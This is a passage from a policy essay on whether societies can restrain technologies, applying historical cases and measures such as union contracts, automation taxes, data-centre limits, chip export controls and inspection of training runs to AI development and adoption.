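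Biological weapons are much easier to hide. The 1972 convention banned them but did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly expanding its programme. Korzekwa considers this the best example of a government doing in secret what others regard as unethical. States that complied gave up relatively little, because an army cannot easily aim an epidemic and the largest powers already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

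Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a real case of restraint. They reply that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to bring any competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. This is reasonable, because a government that cloned its best scientists would have to wait for the children to grow up, giving its rivals plenty of time to respond. The ban on cloning is therefore weak evidence about a technology that brings an advantage within a year.

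The American attempt to control encryption in the 1990s clearly failed. The government classified strong encryption as a munition, which restricted its export, and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device with built-in access for the authorities. Barnett and colleagues write that these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. (They also write that the government prosecuted developers, but its best-known investigation, of the programmer Phil Zimmermann, ended without charges.) The software was free to copy, its users benefited immediately, and officials had little hope of finding out who had it. Present-day controls on AI chips have one advantage, which is that they apply to physical objects that can't be sent over the internet.

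### Technologies that few people remember

Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint has worked because they remember failures of arms control more easily than weapons nobody built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust". Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Maas adds that when a state gives up such a project, people tend to assume that the technology would never have worked, and that the state would have raced ahead if it could have worked.

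Maas's list is broad, and many of its entries have little to do with self-control. The flying shuttle appeared only in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, because nobody had seen the opportunity. Cost as well as risk ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft. In England, investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them, which suggests that real bans can sometimes work. Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to separate and that concern about risks, treaties or public opinion was decisive in only a few cases.

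AI may itself be one of the delayed technologies. Maas suggests that neural networks, the basis of today's systems, arrived decades late because early hardware and funding favoured a different approach. Dafoe thinks instead that the main ideas had to wait for cheap computing, and that some doctoral student would then have found them anyway. If he is right, suppressing an idea in AI would achieve little, but limiting access to computing power could achieve a lot.

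Maas does not expect AI to be easy to restrain. Past projects were easier to drop when they needed many years of work with no profit along the way, when one institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. AI developers can sell each model while they build the next, and several of them compete.

### What separates success from failure

The table compares the main cases. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above, and several are debatable.

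| Technology | Could people do without it? | Gain for one who breaks ranks | Would others notice? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Yes, by cutting emissions at higher cost | Small share of the benefit | Yes, at full scale | Nobody has deployed it |
| Nuclear power | Yes, with other fuels | Part of the savings | Yes | Blocked in some countries |
| Covid-19 challenge trials | Yes, but more slowly | Probably small | Yes | Held until vaccines existed |
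| Human cloning | Yes | None for decades | Perhaps not | Has held so far |
| Biological weapons | Yes, with other weapons | Uncertain | Often not | Held, with major cheating |
| Nuclear weapons | Partly, with a protector | Large | Often | Nine states have them |
| Strong encryption | No | Immediate | Rarely | Controls collapsed |

Barnett and colleagues are right that restraint lasted longest where people had a substitute and where anyone who abandoned restraint would gain little or have to wait for the benefit. But nuclear weapons do not fit this rule neatly, since most states that considered them gave up a large advantage. Scarce materials, inspections and allies made up for the lack of a perfect substitute.

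The Soviet Union could cheat on biological weapons for so long partly because the work was difficult to detect, whereas a secret nuclear power station would be hard to hide. Expert opinion matters most while a field is young and needs grants or permits. It can also change fast, as it did on geoengineering after a single scientist broke the taboo.

The effect of accidents is harder to judge. Opponents of nuclear power cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated. Korzekwa is unsure whether such events change the outcome or merely give opponents a good example. The timing of the Italian and German decisions suggests that accidents have some effect of their own. There are too few cases, most of them chosen because restraint worked, to say how much each condition matters.

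### Frontier development and everyday adoption

Frontier development and everyday adoption do well on different conditions.

| Condition that favours restraint | Frontier development | Everyday adoption |
|---|---|---|
| A good substitute | Partly: existing models can do some of the work | Often: people and ordinary software can do many of the tasks |
| A small or slow advantage | No, if developers are right about what comes next | Yes for most firms so far |
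| Gains that go mostly to others | No: developers sell what they build | No: the user keeps much of the saved time |
| Visibility | Partly: data centres are easy to see, but not what they are doing | Rarely for individuals, more often for organisations |
| Scarce inputs | Yes: advanced chips, electricity and skilled researchers | No: a subscription is enough |
| Norms among experts | Weak: the field is large and established | Possible in professions such as medicine |
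| Memorable accidents | Yes, since the break-ins of 2026 | Few: most mistakes are small and scattered |

The best reason to think that governments could restrain frontier development is that it depends on scarce chips and scarce people. Drago reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, when he refused, reportedly raised the offer by 500 million. If a few hundred such people declined to work on a system, the company that wanted it would struggle to replace them. AI development is harder to spot than nuclear power was, which makes restraint more difficult. Korzekwa points out that a reactor under construction is easy to recognise, while a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine.

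The best reason to think people could resist everyday adoption is that most users have gained little from AI so far, so they would lose little by giving it up. That could change quickly if AI improves. Almost none of the other factors that held back earlier technologies would stop a determined user. A student can use a chatbot at home as privately as people used encryption in the 1990s. A hospital is easier to supervise because it keeps records, employs licensed staff and can lose its right to operate. Rules on adoption should therefore work better for organisations than for individuals, and better for a few risky uses than for AI in general.

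Korzekwa adds that two nuclear power stations are about twice as dangerous as one, so a country that builds half as many removes about half of the danger. A single very powerful AI system, however, might endanger everyone. Restraint that worked as well as it did for nuclear power might therefore not be enough, because one developer could cause the disaster that all the others had avoided. Most harms from everyday AI adoption are more like those from power stations, so partial restraint still helps.

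Holding back adoption could also slow frontier development, as it did with nuclear power, where engineers learned less because they built less. Korzekwa is very uncertain whether the same would happen with AI. Developers can test and improve a model inside their own company before anyone else uses it. They need revenue, but one family cancelling its subscription would hardly slow them down.

### Whether a delay counts as success

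Barriers can hold back a technology for a long time, even if, as Barnett and colleagues say, they only delay the inevitable. Japan refused firearms for about eight generations, and most of the people who lived in that period never saw a foreign warship. The refusal also left their descendants badly prepared for Perry's arrival.

Even a short delay can be worth a lot if people use it to make the technology safer. Suppose that over the next 50 years life is worth 10 points a year without a new technology and 12 with it. Introducing the technology now carries a 10% chance of losing everything at once, so the expected total is 540. If five years of safety work would cut the risk to 4%, waiting raises the expected total to 568. Waiting is better if it cuts the risk below about 9.3%. If the risk stays at 10%, waiting only postpones the benefits, and the total falls to 536. The technology arrives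 in every case, so knowing that it is inevitable does not settle whether to wait.

The case for delay is weaker when a technology mainly saves lives. Barnett and colleagues hope that automation will bring cures that greatly extend people's lives. If it does, the people who die during each year of delay could have lived much longer. The challenge trials show that delay can do this kind of harm, and why it is risky to leave the decision to a body that is held accountable for only one kind of mistake.

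Everyday uses of AI rarely carry a risk of losing everything, so the case for delaying them rests on smaller benefits. A school that keeps AI out of its writing lessons for five years before giving in will still have taught five years of pupils to write without it.

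## Measures that change the incentive to adopt

A school can more easily keep AI out of its writing lessons if doing so doesn't hurt its pupils' university applications. People generally keep to a rule for longer when they lose little by obeying it and would lose more by breaking it. Unions, schools, companies and governments can change these incentives in several ways. How well each works depends on who has to agree to it, who checks compliance, and how easily the activity can move somewhere the measure doesn't apply.

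### Union contracts

The contract that Hollywood's writers won after their 2023 strike allows AI but removes much of what a studio could save with it. According to the Writers Guild of America's guide *Know Your Rights* (2026), AI-generated text does not count as literary material. A studio that gives a writer an AI draft must therefore treat her as the first writer of the screenplay and cannot pay her only for a rewrite. If a new screenplay costs 100 and a rewrite costs 40, this term removes the 60 that the studio would otherwise save on the writer's fee by using an AI draft. The studio also cannot require her to use AI, and must tell her if any material it gives her is AI-generated.

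The major studios bargain together, so none of them is put at a disadvantage to the others by signing. They kept these terms when they renewed the contract in 2026, and more than 90% of voting members approved it, according to Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild members ratify new contract with studios* (2026). The renewal did little about training. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* reports that a studio must notify the union if it licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system, and that the union can then ask to discuss the licence. The studios did not promise to pay writers for this use, as Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026) points out. Writers may still use AI if the studio consents, so the contract does not help a writer who fears that a colleague will use it to deliver faster.

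Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won stricter terms. The *Master Contract* between the port employers' alliance USMX and the International Longshoremen's Association covers ports from Maine to Texas until September 2030. It forbids terminals and container-handling equipment that are "devoid of human interaction". An employer that wants other new technology, including software, must first agree on staffing with the union. If local talks don't produce an agreement within 120 days, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter, and an arbitrator decides any issues that remain.

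The union can also demand an audit by an outsider whom both sides choose. A terminal that has broken the rules pays $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. Since October 2026 an experienced docker has earned $54 an hour, so the fine equals the basic pay of about 34 full-time workers. A terminal that could replace more people than that might prefer to pay the fine. But if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour, which would cost the terminal far more.

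The contract has slowed automation at these ports without stopping it. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes partly automated cranes in New Jersey, several of which one worker can handle by video. Employers agreed to add one job for each of these cranes, which still require less labour than conventional ones. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 of these cranes to the 116 it already had. Port operators complain that they are falling behind Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore, according to Fortune (2025). Shippers cannot unload New Jersey cargo in Rotterdam instead, but they could send some of it through the West Coast, where a different union's agreement allows full automation.

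Some newer contracts have strong wording but cover very few people. Seven workers at a bookshop in Washington, D.C., won a clause that allows AI to enhance their work but not replace them, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*. Competing bookshops have made no such promise. Hospitals may find these terms easier to accept, since patients seldom choose a hospital for its low labour costs. Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) reports a first contract of this kind at Allegheny General Hospital. The health care company Kaiser Permanente has agreed to give workers a say in decisions about AI, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*. Most American workers have no union to negotiate such terms.

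### Rules for a whole school

A ban on using AI at home leaves honest students at a disadvantage. A school can reduce that disadvantage by making homework a smaller part of the final grade and supervised examinations a larger part. Suppose AI adds 10 marks out of 100 to a student's homework. A student who does without it finishes 4 marks behind one who uses it if homework counts for 40% of the final grade, but only 1 mark behind if it counts for 10%. Students can still use AI to have a proof explained to them, and the school doesn't have to search their laptops.

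The school can decide this alone and enforce it in the examination hall. However, examinations are a poor way to assess long research projects, so some homework will probably have to count. Pupils also compete with those from other schools. If universities compare coursework from schools with different rules, everyone at the stricter school may be at a disadvantage that only an examination board or education ministry could remove.

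Families could also act together. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest voluntary coordination, taxes and restrictions on children's use as remedies for social media traps. Their evidence best supports rules against features that make non-users worse off. A school could apply the same idea to AI by refusing homework software that gives feedback only to pupils who use its chatbot.

Evidence that school rules reduce AI use is limited, because the Middlebury survey recorded only what students said they would do under a ban.

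### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a firm pay for harm that would otherwise fall on someone else. Suppose a clinic saves 100 a year by letting AI read scans without a second check, and the missed errors cost patients an average of 200 a year. If the clinic has to pay for all of the harm, it will keep the check. If patients can prove only 40% of the harm, the clinic expects to pay 80 and saves money by dropping the check. A law requiring clinics to record what the AI recommended could help patients prove more of the harm, and so change the clinic's decision without banning anything.

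Insurance replaces an uncertain bill with a regular premium. It encourages care only if careful clinics pay lower premiums. If every clinic pays the same premium, a careless clinic still saves 100, and the others help pay for its mistakes.

Legislators and courts can impose liability without firms' consent. Chappidi and Singh found that fear of liability already discourages some organisations from building AI systems. But a small company may go bankrupt before it has paid its victims, and the law rarely compensates anyone for ordinary competition. A shop that loses customers to a rival with AI cannot sue the rival for charging less. Liability can therefore discourage careless adoption, but it does little to relieve the pressure to adopt defensively.

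### An automation tax in one country

The tax that Falk and Tsoukalas propose addresses competition, because it charges a firm for the sales other firms lose to its automation. A legislature can impose it without any firm's agreement. In their example with seven firms, a tax of 0.30 per automated task cuts automation from 65% to 35%.

The tax loses much of its effect if the work can move abroad. Suppose a firm can run its automated tasks from an untaxed country for an extra 0.10 each. It will do so, automate 55% of its tasks and pay no tax. The tax has its full effect only if moving costs at least 0.30 per task. It is easier to avoid on a chatbot, which can answer customers from anywhere, than on a warehouse robot, which has to be where the goods are.

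A government could instead tax automated work according to where the customers live, including the work behind imports. Officials would then have to find out, for example, how a foreign insurer handles its claims. Even for domestic companies, they would need a definition of an automated task that covers new firms, which may never have employed people to do the work. The argument for the tax still rests on economic models, so nobody knows how large these problems would be.

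### Limits on data centres

In 2026 several governments restricted data centres, the buildings that AI runs in. New York began a year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. In August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of data centres, and the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving connections for those that use 75 megawatts or more. Abbott halted their environmental permits in September. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains that the permits resumed on 16 November, but there was no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended.

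Abbott wanted to protect the state's electricity and water, not to slow AI, but the pause showed that a government can learn more from developers when it controls something they need. Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* reports that only 28 of 377 data centre firms replied when regulators had earlier asked about their power and water use. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of projects in the audit responded once they could lose their grid connection for withholding information. By 3 December, however, only six of more than 400 projects were open to letting ERCOT publish their answers.

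It is harder to say how much computing capacity the pause delayed. The queue held more than 1,800 projects totalling 474 gigawatts, about five times the state's record demand, but many of them would never have gone ahead. ERCOT gave only 204 projects, totalling 66 gigawatts, a conditional place in its top tier. The grid pause exempted sites that generate their own electricity and sites outside ERCOT's territory, such as those in El Paso. Soon after permits resumed, SpaceX received one for a $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January.

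None of this gave a firm in Houston much reason to change its plans for AI, since it can use a model that runs in another state. Limits on data centres would reduce adoption only if they covered enough places to make AI noticeably more expensive or scarce.

### Rules and promises among developers

A common legal standard binds all developers on the same day, so none has to risk slowing down first. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Its first version would have stopped states from adding certain new duties. In November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). According to *November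 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also require audits when AI systems help to build their successors, but Trahan's Republican co-sponsor had not yet agreed to the changes.

A threshold of this kind goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a model takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today and better methods halve that number every year. After three years, developers could train an equally capable model with 0.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the law would no longer cover them. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold or base it on what a model can do.

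Without a law, a developer can limit its risk with a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back only while its rival does. In both of the small games at the start, a firm earns 1 point per round if it holds back alone and 2 if both firms go ahead. Suppose the rival goes ahead from the beginning. Over ten rounds, a firm that always holds back earns 10 points, and one that never does earns 20. A firm that made the conditional promise and notices the breach after one round earns 19, so it loses 1 point instead of 10. If it takes five rounds to notice, it loses 5. The promise has to specify what counts as a breach, because otherwise either side can claim that the other has broken it.

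Evaluators with the kind of access METR has at Anthropic can shorten that delay. They could see a training run begin months before a product appears, and could tell rivals that a company was keeping its promise without revealing how its models work. This makes it less risky for a careful company to move first. But evaluators cannot find a project that the company hides from them, and they can stop a project only if a contract or law gives them that power.

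### Permission to coordinate

American antitrust law makes it risky for developers to agree on a slower pace, as the subscribers' lawsuit showed. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the existing exemptions as only partial protection. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A much narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let companies share information about threats such as loss of control over AI systems, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

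Companies may not need new permission to share such information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement in which the antitrust agencies said that sharing technical facts about cyber threats was unlikely to cause legal problems. Two laboratories can therefore probably warn each other about a dangerous flaw. But the statement does not settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it, so a joint promise to train at half speed would remain risky. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, and the head of its antitrust division has offered to meet any laboratory that has a concern.

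Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, supports the smaller firms' objection that a slowdown would protect the leaders. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

The objection has some force against common standards. A $10 million audit costs 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $100 million. Legislators can largely solve this by exempting small developers, as the FRONTIER Act's threshold may do. The objection is much stronger against a broad exemption, under which the leaders could agree among themselves how fast the whole industry moves. A government could reduce that danger by approving only specific, published agreements that smaller companies can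 join and that expire after a fixed time. The objection is weakest against evaluators, since a company that lets them in does not restrict anyone else by doing so.

### Chip controls

A government can restrict a rival's access to advanced chips without the rival's consent, but it needs help from other countries that make or host the chips. The United States does this through export licences. Lau and colleagues describe several ways around these controls. The US government also agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and by May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

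Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that an interim rule in November addressed this by requiring licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Smuggling is another route. That month the government restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company it had investigated for suspected smuggling, and to six other companies in the region.

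These controls make frontier development in China more expensive, but they give its government a reason to make its own chips rather than to hold back. For both sides to hold back, they would need an agreement that each could verify.

### What inspectors could check

Large training runs are easier to check than most uses of AI because they need so much equipment. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and spends 40% of that capacity on useful work, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 30,000 chips about three months. The chips, cooling and other equipment might draw about 42 megawatts. Inspectors could count the chips, compare the site's electricity use with its declared work and ask for records of each run.

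They would find it harder to tell whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions, unless they could examine the software. They also could not detect a new idea that made training more efficient. If such ideas cut the computing needed by 90%, 3,000 chips could finish the run in the same time using about 4 megawatts of power. The site would then look much like an ordinary data centre.

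Imperfect inspections can still deter cheating. Suppose a country gains 10 by secretly breaking an agreement, but inspectors have a probability p of catching it and imposing a penalty of 40. Cheating is then worth 10 − 40p on average, so the penalty deters the country only if p exceeds one quarter. If a country that is caught also loses the 10 it gained, a probability above one fifth is enough.

Inspectors may get several chances to find a secret project. If the project takes three years and they have a 10% chance of finding it each year, their overall chance is 27%. That is just enough to deter a country that expects to gain 10 units from cheating and would face a penalty of 40 if caught, since the expected penalty is 10.8. Cheaper training makes a secret project quicker and easier to hide. If the overall chance of detection fell to 10%, the penalty would have to exceed 100. And if the country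 expected to gain 50, a penalty of 40 would not deter it even if detection were certain. Verification may therefore work for ordinary advantages but fail for a system that could decide a war.

Inspecting training runs also does nothing about models that already exist. The developer of an open-weight model has published the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer cannot recall those copies. An agreement could prevent new open-weight models, but people could keep using and modifying the current ones.

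### Groups that can govern themselves

Some groups can enforce restraint without a government. Ostrom studied farmers, herders and fishers who managed shared resources for generations. The successful groups usually knew who belonged, let members help write the rules, monitored one another easily, started with small penalties and settled disputes quickly. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each citizen send only as many cows to the common pasture as he could feed through the winter, and anybody could check by counting the cows.

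The dockworkers' contract has many of the same features. It covers a fixed group of ports, and both sides help run it. An outsider checks compliance, and cranes, like cows, are easy to count. Violations lead to a fine before a stoppage.

Parents in one school class cannot see into one another's homes, so they are more likely to keep an agreement if teachers also set enough work in class to show which pupils can write without help. Freelancers who compete on a worldwide website meet hardly any of Ostrom's conditions. They do not know who their competitors are, and new ones arrive every day, so any restraint would have to come from the website or the law.

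Frontier AI developers are a small enough group to negotiate an agreement, as are the United States and China, but neither group is likely to keep one without outside checks. Newcomers can catch up with the frontier developers, and much of the developers' work is secret. Starting with a small penalty for violations doesn't work if a single breach could be disastrous or give the violator a permanent lead. The United States and China have the same difficulty, and no authority above them can settle their disputes.

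A group that can restrain itself may do so at other people's expense. Törbel's farmers protected a pasture they all depended on, but port employers and dockworkers can pass the cost of slower automation on to buyers of imported goods.

### What restraint costs

Any rule broad enough to stop harmful adoption will probably stop some useful adoption too. A hospital-wide ban on AI, for example, would stop a doctor from using it to help finish her notes, even though that use harms nobody. The technology trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through tax revenue from the growth that faster adoption would bring. Broadband Breakfast notes that this estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. CCIA's members would also benefit from the change, so the figure is a poor guide to how much is lost when rules slow adoption.

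Enforcement can also require surveillance. To keep pupils from using AI at home, a school would have to monitor their devices, and perhaps their parents'. Inspecting large data centres would intrude on far fewer people, though it could expose business or military secrets. Limits on frontier development therefore invade privacy less than limits on everyday use, at least while training still needs large sites.

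An authority that can stop a training run or refuse a chip licence also has power over who may compete. Officials can use that power to favour friends, and companies have good reason to lobby them. The American decision to allow H200 sales followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. Publishing decisions, allowing appeals to a court and setting expiry dates would make abuse harder, but would slow the response to an emergency.

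The table compares the measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Payoff it changes | Who must agree | Enforcement | Main leak | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers' contract | Removes the saving on fees from AI drafts | Union and studios | Union claims under the contract | Writers' own use of AI; training | Terms survived renewal in 2026 |
| Dockworkers' contract | Adds staffing costs and fines | Union and port employers | Audits, arbitration, stoppages | Partial automation; other ports | No full automation allowed until 2030 |
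| School-wide grading rules | Reduces the marks lost without AI | School or examination board | Supervised examinations | Homework; competition with other schools | Little evidence beyond surveys |
| Liability and insurance | Makes adopters pay for injuries | Legislators or courts | Lawsuits and premiums | Harm that is hard to prove; bankrupt firms | Some organisations avoid risky systems |
| Automation tax | Charges firms for rivals' lost sales | Legislators | Tax audits | Work that moves abroad | Evidence from models only |
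| Data-centre limits | Makes computing slower or dearer to build | State or national government | Permits and grid connections | Other places; private generators | Texas obtained data; effect on AI use unclear |
| Common legal standards | Removes the advantage of a less careful rival | Legislators | Audits and fines | Foreign developers; outdated thresholds | FRONTIER Act still under revision |
| Embedded evaluators | Shortens the time a breach stays hidden | Each developer | Access agreements and published findings | Hidden projects; ignored findings | METR has begun work inside Anthropic |
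| Conditional commitments | Limits the loss from going first | The developers named | Return to full speed after a breach | Vague terms; slow detection | Public support but no shared speed limit |
| Antitrust permission | Reduces the legal risk of coordination | Congress or regulators | Review of specific agreements | Collusion that safety does not require | Officials doubt the need for an exemption |
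| Chip controls | Raise a rival's development costs | Exporting and host countries | Licences and export bans | Smuggling, rental, domestic chips | Rental rule tightened in November |
| Verification of training runs | Raises the expected cost of cheating | The rival states | Inspections and penalties | Cheaper training; existing open-weight models | No US–China agreement to limit training |
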